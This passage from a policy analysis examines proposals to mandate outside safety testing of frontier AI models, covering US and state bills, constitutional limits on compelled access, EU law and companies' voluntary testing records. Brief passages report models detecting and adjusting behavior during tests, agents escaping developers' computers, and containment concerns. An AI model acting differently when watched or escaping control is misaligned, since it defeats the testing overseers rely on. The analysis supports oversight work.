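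An earlier version, the Great American AI Act, would have made CAISI's director responsible for licensing, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The director could also have ordered extra audits. CAISI would then have had legal power over evaluations, even though private firms would have carried them out.

### State law and the bill's prospects

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that the sponsor's summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the bill would override, so the word "new" may not spare existing laws. The commentary also notes that the ban on state laws does not depend on the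 federal duties. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules, states might still be unable to enforce their own.

The bill went to two House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to consider it in September, and he hoped to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

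On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that she had not released the full text. The revision could preserve Illinois's audit requirement if that requirement proved stricter than the federal one, but it would deny the industry much of what it hoped to gain from a national law.

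Trahan may have to proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would also extend disclosure and audit duties to recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop new AI models largely without people. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, it will expire and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

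### Review by a government agency instead

Some members of Congress would rather have the government examine the models itself. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and thinks private audits alone are not enough, according to Amuse on X.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that developers would have to provide the weights and the software needed to run them. The bill covers models based on their dangerous capabilities, regardless of how much computing was used to train them. After a seven-day warning, a developer that refused access could be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the agency's guidance.

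The agency could not stop a release or require a fix, and the bill does not specify what happens if testing takes longer than 21 days. Warner's bill would give the government a firm right to test models but very little power to act on the results. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model but would not guarantee anyone a test before release.

A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal goes further than either. It would require developers to join an evaluation program run by the Department of Energy. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to provide code, training data and weights on request, and could not release a covered model, even as open source, unless they complied.

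Government testers can compare a model's answers with classified information, and they do not depend on the developer for business. But a government test may produce no public report, as CAISI's difficulties with publication suggest. If an intelligence agency held the weights of every leading model, they could be stolen from there too, and some people would worry about how the agency might use them. A private verifier could often work on the developer's premises without keeping a copy of the weights.

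### California's two laws of September 2026

California has started by trying to improve the supply of evaluators. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets standards for independent verification organizations and another that creates a registry of evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes both laws, and neither appears to require a developer to hire an evaluator or give one access. If so, they might remain in force even under the original FRONTIER Act, which would override only obligations on developers.

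Newsom also asked a group of experts whether California should require the most powerful AI companies to have evaluators working inside them, and whether it should define an adequate audit. The group was due to report its recommendations in November 2026. A duty to admit evaluators would still need legislation.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state legislator who worked on both laws, worries that evaluators depend on the companies they examine. She told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators have said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Caroline Siegel-Singh of the think tank FAS compares this with the bond market before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. Siegel-Singh thinks companies and governments should pay evaluators from a shared fund.

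A registry would not solve this problem if developers could still choose their preferred evaluator from it. A regulator could assign evaluators instead, as it effectively does with researchers under Article 40. This would reduce the developer's influence over its evaluator, but the evaluator might not understand the developer's systems.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organizations assessed only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum, and that assessors may find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. That seems a real drawback for a company like Anthropic, which has given METR more access than most laws would require. It matters less when the company would otherwise admit nobody.

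### Illinois and New York

The Illinois legislature went further than California in May 2026 by passing SB 315, which requires annual audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

As amended, New York's RAISE Act largely follows SB 53 and does not require an outside audit. It is due to take effect in 2027. A bill introduced in the New York State Senate would add one of the stronger systems of private verification. A state office would accredit the verifiers and could revoke their accreditation. It would decide how much access large developers must give them, which would avoid the FRONTIER Act's uncertainty over weights. The office could also temporarily bar verifiers' employees from taking jobs with frontier developers, so that they would have less reason to please a future employer.

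### Who chooses, who pays and who can sue

The evaluator's position varies more between these laws than the word "independent" suggests. The table includes Warner's bill for comparison, although the bill's testers would work for the government.

| Law or bill | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | If the company refuses access | Can the evaluator sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 37 audits (in force) | The platform | The platform | Commission fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover | Perhaps under its contract |
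| DSA, Article 40 internal data (in force) | Researchers apply and a national regulator approves them | The researchers' funders | The same fine | Uncertain; a German court has accepted that researchers can sue over public data |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit (proposed) | The developer | The developer | Up to $1 million a day, and a possible court order | Perhaps under its contract |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier (proposed) | The developer, from those with a federal license | Presumably the developer | The same penalties | Perhaps under its contract; it can also report the refusal to attorneys general |
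| Secure AI Act (proposed) | Nobody; the National Security Agency does the testing | The government | At least $100,000 a day while the model is available | The attorney general would enforce the duty |
| California's September 2026 laws | No apparent duty to admit one | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not under these laws |

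## Constitutional and property limits on compelled access

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act or the Secure AI Act, a developer could still ask a court to strike the law down, because the US Constitution limits the powers a statute can give an agency. The developer would probably argue that the law authorized unreasonable searches, took the developer's property without payment, forced it to speak or gave public power to private firms. No American court appears to have ruled on these arguments in a case about testing a frontier model. The closest precedents involve a plumbing business, motels, a strawberry grower and a pesticide company.

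### Searches of business premises

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), a federal workplace safety inspector tried to inspect an electrical and plumbing business that the agency had picked through its usual selection process, without any complaint against it. Bill Barlow, who ran the business, refused to let the inspector into the employees' work area without a warrant. The safety statute authorized inspections without one, but the Supreme Court held that this authorization violated the Fourth Amendment because it gave inspectors in the field almost unlimited discretion over whom to search and when.

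Such a warrant is fairly easy to get. The agency can show a judge that it chose the company under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as how often it intends to inspect each kind of business. It does not have to show that the company has probably broken the law. The judge can issue the warrant without telling the company, so the agency can still make a surprise visit. An agency that tested frontier models could plan to examine every model above a certain size once before release.

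In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court considered a law that required hotels to keep guest records and show them to any police officer on demand. Police could immediately arrest an operator who refused, and the penalty was up to six months in jail. By five votes to four, the Court held the inspection requirement unconstitutional because operators had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing a penalty.

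A law only has to offer this review, and most businesses will never use it. The officer can issue an administrative subpoena, typically a simple form, and a hearing takes place only if the operator objects. An administrative law judge, who hears cases within an agency, can conduct the hearing. The Court cited a 2002 count of about 335 federal administrative subpoena powers, so Congress would have many examples to follow.

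Whether testing a model counts as a search probably depends on the kind of access involved. Under *Barlow's*, an inspector needs no warrant to observe what the public can observe. A government tester who opens an ordinary account and sends prompts is therefore probably not searching the developer's property. Testing an unreleased model against the developer's wishes, or reading the developer's internal safety records, is more like entering the nonpublic work area in *Barlow's*.

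The Fourth Amendment might apply even if private evaluators do the testing. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests carried out by private railroads, because federal rules required some of the tests and strongly encouraged others. A court could similarly treat a private evaluator as the government's agent if a statute forces the developer to give the evaluator access.

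The daily fines in Warner's Secure AI Act could be open to challenge if they kept growing while a judge considered the developer's objection, because the developer, like the hotel operators in *Patel*, would have to risk a penalty to object. Congress could suspend the fines until the judge ruled, but the developer might use the delay to alter the model or delete records. The Court addressed a similar risk in *Patel* by saying that police who suspect tampering may guard a hotel's registry until the hearing. Here, a judge could order the developer to keep the current version of the model and its logs unchanged.

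### Could AI be a closely regulated industry?

In a few closely regulated industries, the government can inspect without a warrant. By 2015 the Supreme Court had recognized only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards.

The junkyard case, *New York v. Burger* (1987), set out the conditions for such inspections. Police had searched a Brooklyn junkyard and found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search because New York had a substantial interest in reducing car theft, needed warrantless inspections to pursue it, and had passed a statute that the Court considered an adequate substitute for a warrant. Owners could learn from the statute that they would be inspected regularly and by whom, and the statute limited the inspections' time, place and scope.

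The government's best argument for adding frontier AI to the industries it can inspect without a warrant comes from a mining case, *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981). Stone quarries did not have the long history of government regulation that underground mines did, but the Court allowed warrantless safety inspections of them. It reasoned that if a long history of regulation were required, a new and very dangerous industry, such as nuclear power, could never qualify. Frontier AI is also new, and several of its leading developers have warned that it could cause a catastrophe.

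At present the argument would probably fail, because American law does not regulate AI development closely. In *Patel*, Los Angeles pointed to hotels' licenses, taxes and sanitary standards, but the Court found that these did not amount to a comprehensive regulatory scheme. Frontier developers face even fewer industry-specific rules, mostly state duties to publish and report. Congress would also have trouble using a testing requirement as proof that the industry was already closely regulated. Los Angeles did not argue that its hotel ordinance itself made hotels a closely regulated industry, and the Court called that wise. Law professor Rory Little thought the decision had narrowed the exception in general, as he wrote in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*.

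A detailed federal licensing system for AI might change this, but the government would still have to show that it needed to inspect without a warrant. That is difficult when a judge can approve a surprise inspection in private. State laws may face a stricter rule. New York's highest court rejected the exception under the state constitution in 1992, so New York could not rely on it for a state testing law. Since the warrants are easy to get, legislators would lose little by providing for them from the start.

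### Cedar Point and the right to keep people out

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. A California regulation let union organizers onto farms to talk to workers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the regulation took the growers' right to exclude people from their land. The visits were a taking even though they were short, but their length would affect how much the state owed.

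The Court treats most regulation of property more leniently. A rule that merely restricts how owners use their property is a taking only if it goes too far. Courts usually decide this by weighing the rule's economic effect, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. The majority refused to use this balancing test for a right of entry.

A developer could argue that a law requiring it to give evaluators desks in its offices is much the same as the California regulation. Both let outsiders from a private organization onto private premises for a limited purpose, and the evaluators might stay for months.

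The government could reply that the majority expected most health and safety inspections to survive. The government may require access in return for a benefit such as a permit, license or registration, if the access is related to the harm and roughly proportionate to it, as in *Koontz*. The Court's examples included inspections of pesticides, drugs and nuclear materials. A law that required developers to register frontier models and made safety testing a condition of registration would fit this exception fairly well.

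A law that ordered developers to admit evaluators would be more exposed to a takings challenge, because developers do not generally need the government's permission to sell a model. The Court has said that the government cannot treat basic and familiar uses of property as a special benefit and demand concessions in return. Sachs (2022), in *Safety, Health, and Union Access in Cedar Point Nursery*, reads *Cedar Point* as also allowing required access that avoids a risk to the public, whether or not the owner gets a benefit. The opinion gives this reading some support, since the majority objected in part that the union regulation had nothing to do with any public risk. Congress would still be safer using registration, in case other judges read the opinion more narrowly.

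### Remote access to a model

In many tests, the tester sends prompts remotely and uses some of the developer's computing time. *Cedar Point* was about a right to physically enter and occupy land, so it probably does not cover such tests. California property law gives computer owners limited protection against unwanted messages. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the state's highest court held that a former Intel employee who sent critical emails to thousands of its staff had not committed trespass to Intel's computers, because the emails had not damaged or impaired them.

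Courts would therefore probably apply the balancing test to remote access. A few weeks of queries would cost a company with billions in revenue very little. Requiring it to reserve a large amount of computing for testers just before a launch could cost much more, so a statute should limit that requirement or provide compensation.

The developer has a stronger argument if the law requires it to hand over the weights, as Warner's bill would. The Court's rule on physical takings covers personal property as well as land. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it held that the government took raisin growers' property by making them set aside part of their crop. But the growers lost those raisins, while a developer that gives the government a copy of its weights can still use the original. The developer would be objecting to the loss of exclusive control, which makes the case more like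 one about trade secrets.

The FRONTIER Act lets developers require annual auditors to work on company premises, which may also provide a defense against a claim based on physical entry. A developer that insisted on on-site work when the auditor was willing to work remotely would struggle to argue that Congress had forced it to let someone into the building.

A developer that won a takings claim would normally receive compensation from the federal government, but could not usually stop the testing on that ground. Fair compensation for the use of a small amount of office space would be low, while a leak of training methods could cost the company far more.

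### Secrets submitted to the government

Monsanto spent more than $23.6 million developing the health, safety and environmental data it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. Congress later let the agency publish much of this data and use it to assess competitors' products. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so disclosing them can be a taking.

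The result depended on what protection the statute guaranteed when Monsanto submitted each piece of data. From October 1972 to September 1978, the statute guaranteed protection for data that the company had designated as trade secrets, so violating that guarantee could be a taking. The statute contained no such guarantee before October 1972. After September 1978, it specified what the agency could disclose, and Monsanto still chose to submit data because it wanted to sell pesticides. The Court found no taking of data submitted in either of these periods.

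Congress should therefore decide who may see a developer's information before requiring the developer to provide it. The criminal law against leaks by federal employees is not enough, because the Court held that it does not guarantee confidentiality. New publication rules should also exempt material that developers have already given to CAISI in confidence. The promise in *Monsanto* was in a statute, and a promise in a memorandum might carry less weight, but Congress can easily avoid that dispute by exempting this material.

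A developer would try to limit *Monsanto* by pointing to *Horne*, a case brought by raisin growers. The Court in *Horne* distinguished *Monsanto* on the ground that the company had received permission to sell a hazardous product, whereas raisins are a healthy snack. A court would have to decide whether a frontier model is closer to a hazardous product or an ordinary one. Test results showing that models can help people attack power grids would be useful evidence for the government.

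Publishing a developer's secrets is legally much riskier for the government than showing them to evaluators. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state their ingredient lists, which it could then publish. Publication would have destroyed the value of the companies' recipes. An evaluator with a duty of confidentiality can read a developer's secrets without destroying their value, although the developer may still worry that the evaluator will later work for a competitor.

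### Opening a model and publishing a report

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, including speech by companies. A duty to let someone test a model should usually survive a First Amendment challenge, because it regulates what the developer does without requiring it to express an opinion. The Supreme Court considered a comparable access requirement in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). Congress had told universities to give military recruiters the same access as other employers or lose federal money, and law schools objected because they opposed the military's exclusion of openly gay people. The Court unanimously held that the schools remained free to criticize the military and that admitting its recruiters did not amount to endorsing it.

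Publication duties are more vulnerable. Courts are fairly tolerant of rules that make businesses disclose facts about their products, but less tolerant of rules that make them give their views on controversial subjects. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A law could therefore more safely require a developer to report how often testers got past its filters than to explain which political statements it considers harmful.

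The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to publish its verifier's report, including any criticism of the developer. The developer might object to publishing an opinion it disputes on an open question, such as whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The government could reply that the report is plainly the verifier's own work. It would be simpler for the agency to publish the report, along with any response from the developer.

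Developers might also claim that the model itself is speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, though they accept that the law on software is unsettled. Even if a model is speech, testing it does not stop anyone from publishing it. Requiring developers to wait for the results before release is harder to defend, because it could be a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it takes place. Mark and Scher still expect courts to allow a government approval system for model releases, partly because its procedures would protect developers.

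### Private evaluators doing public work

A developer might accept that Congress can order safety tests but object to private firms running them. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court considered a law that let the larger coal producers and the miners' representatives agree on binding working hours for the whole industry. Smaller producers would have had to follow rules written partly by their competitors. The Court held this unconstitutional and called it delegation "in its most obnoxious form."

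The Court has been much more accepting when private bodies advise and the government decides. In 1940 it upheld a revised coal law under which industry boards proposed prices for a federal commission to approve. For the fund that subsidizes phone and internet service, a private nonprofit calculates how much telecommunications companies should contribute each quarter, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reviews and approves the figure (Inside Global Tech, *Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of the Universal Service Fund*, 2025). In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld this arrangement six to three because the FCC had kept all the decision-making authority and used the nonprofit only for non-binding advice.

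The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would mostly stay within this limit. They would report their findings, but only public officials and courts could suspend a release or enforce access. A law would be much easier to challenge if a verifier's bad report automatically blocked a release, or if verifiers wrote the safety standards without the government's approval.

Access itself is a harder case because, under the bill's "reasonably necessary" standard, a verifier would make the first judgment about what it needs. Courts have disagreed about whether a private authority that Congress created to make horse racing safer can investigate stables and punish violations under the FTC's supervision. In 2024 one federal appeals court held the authority's enforcement powers unconstitutional because the FTC could review its decisions only after it had acted. Two others had upheld the arrangement, and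 in June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*. To reduce the constitutional risk, Congress could let an agency decide any dispute about access before the developer faces a penalty. That procedure could also provide the neutral review that *Patel* requires, if the deciding official is independent of the testers.

### The European approach

EU law protects similar interests, but it relies more on courts to review access afterward. The Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property and the freedom to run a business, and any limit on these rights must be proportionate, meaning that it serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary. The AI Act also requires the Commission to respect the confidentiality of trade secrets and source code.

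In *Deutsche Bahn v Commission*, decided four days before *Patel* in June 2015, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may inspect a company's offices without a judge's prior approval, because the company can challenge the inspection afterward. But the Court annulled two of the Commission's inspection decisions because, before the first inspection, the Commission had told its officials about a suspicion outside that inspection's stated purpose, and they had found documents relevant to it. Similarly, an order to test a model for cyber risks would be weak grounds for reading all of the provider's documents about pricing.

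The EU courts also protect secrets before they are disclosed. In 1986 the Court of Justice held that the Commission had to give the chemical company Akzo a chance to go to court before showing a competitor documents that Akzo considered confidential. An American statute could likewise let a developer go to court before a tester's findings are published.

### What a durable statute would contain

These objections bear more on how to draft a mandate than on whether to have one. An American statute would be reasonably safe from them if it defined the scope of testing, gave developers a neutral review, protected their secrets and kept a public agency in charge.

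Congress should specify which models the law covers, which risks justify a test, and what kinds of access testers may demand, including access to weights if it wants to allow that. It should also set a normal time limit. A published plan for choosing models would make it harder for officials to single out a company they dislike. Tying the tests to registration would help the government defend against a claim based on *Cedar Point*.

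Developers should get each demand in writing and have a few days to object to a judge or an independent official before any fine starts. Testers would have to keep information confidential even after their work ends, and the statute should say in advance what the agency may publish. Private evaluators could recommend further tests or a delay, but the agency should make any binding decision, and a court should be able to review it.

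Suppose such a statute had been in force when the developer cut off its tester on day ten, after the finding about the power grid. The agency could order the developer that afternoon to restore access and preserve the model. The developer might object, and a judge might take three days to reject the objection. The tester would then resume work on day thirteen, and the statute could extend the test by the days lost. However, if the developer planned to release the model on day twelve, it could do so before the neutral review ended. Congress could prevent this by requiring a short pause in the release during the hearing, but the pause would need its own legal justification and a quick appeal.

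## Does safety testing need a mandate? The argument premise by premise

A legislature could probably require safety testing in a form that would survive a court challenge, but it would still have to decide whether a requirement is worthwhile. The argument for one runs roughly as follows:

1. Testing protects the public only if it covers every relevant developer, goes deep enough to find serious problems, and yields results that the developer cannot suppress.
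2. Agreement reaches only willing developers, on terms they accept.
3. Reputation, customers, insurers and rivals do not close that gap.
4. A mandate would do better than the cooperation it might displace.

Someone can accept every step of the argument except the last and still oppose a mandate, because a badly designed law might replace cooperation that was working better.

### What testing has to achieve

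Partial testing can protect people too. CAISI and UK AISI had no power over Anthropic when they found ways past its filters, but the company still fixed the weaknesses.

Gaps in testing coverage matter more for some dangers than for others. Someone who wants help making a pathogen can try every capable model and use whichever refuses least, so one untested model can undo much of the good that testing did elsewhere. But if testing at three companies out of five prevents AI agents from breaking out of their developers' computers, the total risk of a breakout still falls.

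Not all results have to be public, either. A working recipe for an attack should stay secret, but someone outside the developer who can respond has to know about it.

The weakness of current testing methods is a bigger difficulty, because requiring a test by law does not make it more informative. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Models also increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching.

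Deeper access may not solve this. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and argues that even full access to a model's weights and training logs does not help enough when the model adjusts its behavior during tests. Its ratings are one analyst's judgments, offered as hypotheses. Companies can also mislead testers. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. The lowest level matches the best current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible.

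The tests are still worth having. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence about safety, and Alex Mallen thinks they show fairly strongly that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. A legislature could reasonably require such tests, but it would be wrong to treat a pass as proof of safety.

### What companies did with their promises

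Safety testing that depends on consent covers only the developers that agree to it. Several groups have tried to find out how many do by scoring companies against their own promises.

In 2023, 15 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to have independent experts help attack their major new models before release. Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, using what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately. They agreed about 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

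Eight of the 16 companies had published evidence of external testing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their testing covered all the risks listed in the commitments, and only those two showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that tested without disclosing it would get the same score as one that did not test. Some signatories, such as Palantir, have little to do with training frontier models. But Amazon and Microsoft were among the companies without evidence of external testing, and both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry association. Outsiders could not tell whether they had kept the promise, because the White House had set up no way to monitor it.

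At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a second set of promises that overlaps with the first. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) includes "internal and external red-teaming" for severe and novel threats, and a promise to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, reported that most signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had broken some part of the framework promise. These failures are weak evidence about whether the companies let anyone test their models.

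The frameworks that did appear were often weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. The paper acknowledges that low scores may be natural in such a young field. It also found that companies often wrote that they "may consider" an important step, which makes it hard to show later that they broke a promise.

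The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most recent scoring of external testing and uses evidence up to June 3, 2026. The institute campaigns for stronger AI safety measures, but seven outside experts did the grading. Of the nine developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI reported that outsiders had tested their flagship models before release. Z.ai, a Chinese company, told the institute that it had commissioned no such testing. The institute found no public mention of any by Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral, and none in xAI's report on Grok 4.1, which predates xAI's agreement with CAISI. None of the nine reported that outsiders had checked the quality of its own safety evaluations.

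The four companies that reported testing had set quite different terms:

| | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7) | Meta (Muse Spark) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest access | Version without safety training or filters; reasoning text if needed | Filters relevant to the tester's subject turned off | Pre-release version with full reasoning text | Version without safety training or filters |
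| Longest continuous access | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | Not reported | Not reported |
| Publishing pre-release results | Needs OpenAI's approval | Google publishes its own summary | Allowed after company review and possible redaction | Not reported |
| Finished before wide use inside the company? | No | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |

OpenAI's answer about internal use matters most for dangers such as sabotage or escape, because GPT-5.5 was already in use throughout the company before outside evaluators had finished testing it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since given evaluators deeper access under their autumn contracts, so the table probably understates what the two companies now allow.

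Most of the leading American developers are therefore willing to have some outside testing, on terms they largely control. Outside testing is most lacking among the other developers, and an American mandate would not reach all of them, since a Chinese company with no business in the United States could ignore it. But several of these companies publish their weights, so testers don't need permission once a model is released.

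### Reputation, customers, insurers and rivals

Bad publicity does influence some companies. Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their work with outside evaluators after the incidents of summer 2026. Criticism has not had the same effect on xAI, which fell from fourth to seventh place in the Future of Life Institute's index and, for the first time, did not return the institute's survey.

Reputational pressure also depends on people noticing when a company weakens a promise. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tracked 710 commitments through 12 revisions of developers' safety frameworks. Of the 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it somewhere less binding. Someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would not have learned what had changed for 64% of significant changes under a strict test, or 30% under a lenient one. Companies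 were also more likely to leave out changes that weakened a commitment than changes that strengthened one.

One of the changes concerned outside testing. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access." The next version of its framework contained only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and OpenAI's 12-item list of changes did not include this one. A language model did the first round of coding for the study, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

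Customers could insist on tested models. Brundage and colleagues want governments to do so when they buy AI, especially for health and defense. But customers mainly worry about harm to themselves. The people hurt by an AI-assisted attack may never have been the developer's customers, in which case they couldn't have pressured it by switching to a competitor.

Insurers have a better record in other industries. After a steam boiler explosion killed someone at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the first of the TÜV inspection companies. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, would like something similar for AI, with lower premiums for companies that accept credible outside assessments. They doubt that this would work yet, because an AI disaster could be global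 while most insured accidents are local. They think legislators would first need to make developers clearly liable for harm, so this route also needs a law, but one on liability rather than a testing mandate.

Competition can both encourage openness and weaken safety commitments. OpenAI announced its agreement with METR a month after Anthropic did, and it probably did not want to look less open. But the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and some had made a pause depend on what competitors did. Good practice seems to spread slowly. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could score 54%, three times the median, by copying the best of what its competitors already promised.

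The White House Accord of September 2026 relies on all of these pressures, since Trump told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort. The Accord covers five of the nine developers in the index, including xAI. But NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the Accord does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor and still follow the Accord's recommendations.

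### Evaluators' time, money and independence

Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what models can do, says outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted. SecureBio got only four days with OpenAI's Astra model and reduced the scope of its assessment.

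A law could require more time for testing, but it could not quickly increase the number of evaluators. Brundage and colleagues list expanding the profession without lowering its quality among the most urgent problems. If every large developer had to commission a thorough evaluation of every release next year, some of the work would probably go to firms with very little experience of frontier models.

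Existing evaluators also need money, and many are small enough that one developer's contract matters a great deal to them. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it and ignored signs of fraud. Even evaluators that refuse payment depend somewhat on developers. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it an incentive to keep relations "cordial."

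A mandate would not make evaluators independent if developers still chose and paid them. Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay evaluators instead. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. The companies could set up such a fund without a law, but a statute would prevent any of them from declining to contribute.

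### The case for staying voluntary

Agreements are quicker than legislation. METR's team was working inside Anthropic about a month after Dario Amodei called for independent evaluation. In 2024 the British government promised a law on testing, but UK AISI still depended on developers' consent in 2026. Illinois has passed its audit law, but the first annual audits are not due until 2028, when today's models will be long out of date.

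Voluntary measures are also easier to change than laws. A testing law drafted in 2023 might well have described tests for chatbots and missed the agents that caused the trouble in 2026. Wang and colleagues note that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches, use the same approach in several countries, and pursue goals other than minimizing legal risk.

Perhaps the most serious objection to a mandate is that it could make developers less candid. If METR were collecting evidence for a regulator, Anthropic's staff might talk to it less openly, because the company's lawyers would want to check what they said. METR might then learn less even though it had a firmer right to ask. A good statute could reduce this problem with protections like those for American pilots, who can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA and be shielded from some penalties. But it is easier to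 write a duty to answer questions than a duty to mention things the evaluator did not think to ask about.

Large developers might also shape a mandate to suit themselves. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already have the lawyers, technical staff and government contacts to handle a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Legislators can exempt small companies, as the FRONTIER Act would, but that would not stop the largest companies from lobbying for tests they already pass.

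Finally, officials could abuse the power. Eastland reports that members of the Trump administration distrusted the groups best suited to evaluate models, partly because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favor slowing AI development. David Sacks dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience." An administration with these views could refuse to license experienced evaluators, or order unusually intrusive tests of a company it disliked. The government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 makes this a reasonable fear. But this fear is also a reason to want a statute, since a well-drafted one would require officials to give reasons and allow an appeal.

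### The case for a mandate

A developer has the most reason to end a test when it is going badly, so voluntary access is least dependable when the public most needs testing to continue. This applies even to the companies with the best records. Anthropic, for example, reportedly released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI first.

A common rule would also help the careful companies. A developer that delays a release for a month of outside testing gives its competitors a month's advantage. If all of them had to wait, each would lose much less ground to competitors under the same law.

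In the summer of 2026, three heads of leading companies, Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, each published a proposal for outside testing of frontier models before release. According to Axios, Amodei wants a federal agency, modeled on the aviation regulator, with the power to block releases from the day it opens. Hassabis prefers a standards body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee, like the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Its reviews would be voluntary at first but could become a condition of selling a model. Altman proposes an international forum led by the United States that would certify companies and countries, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites.

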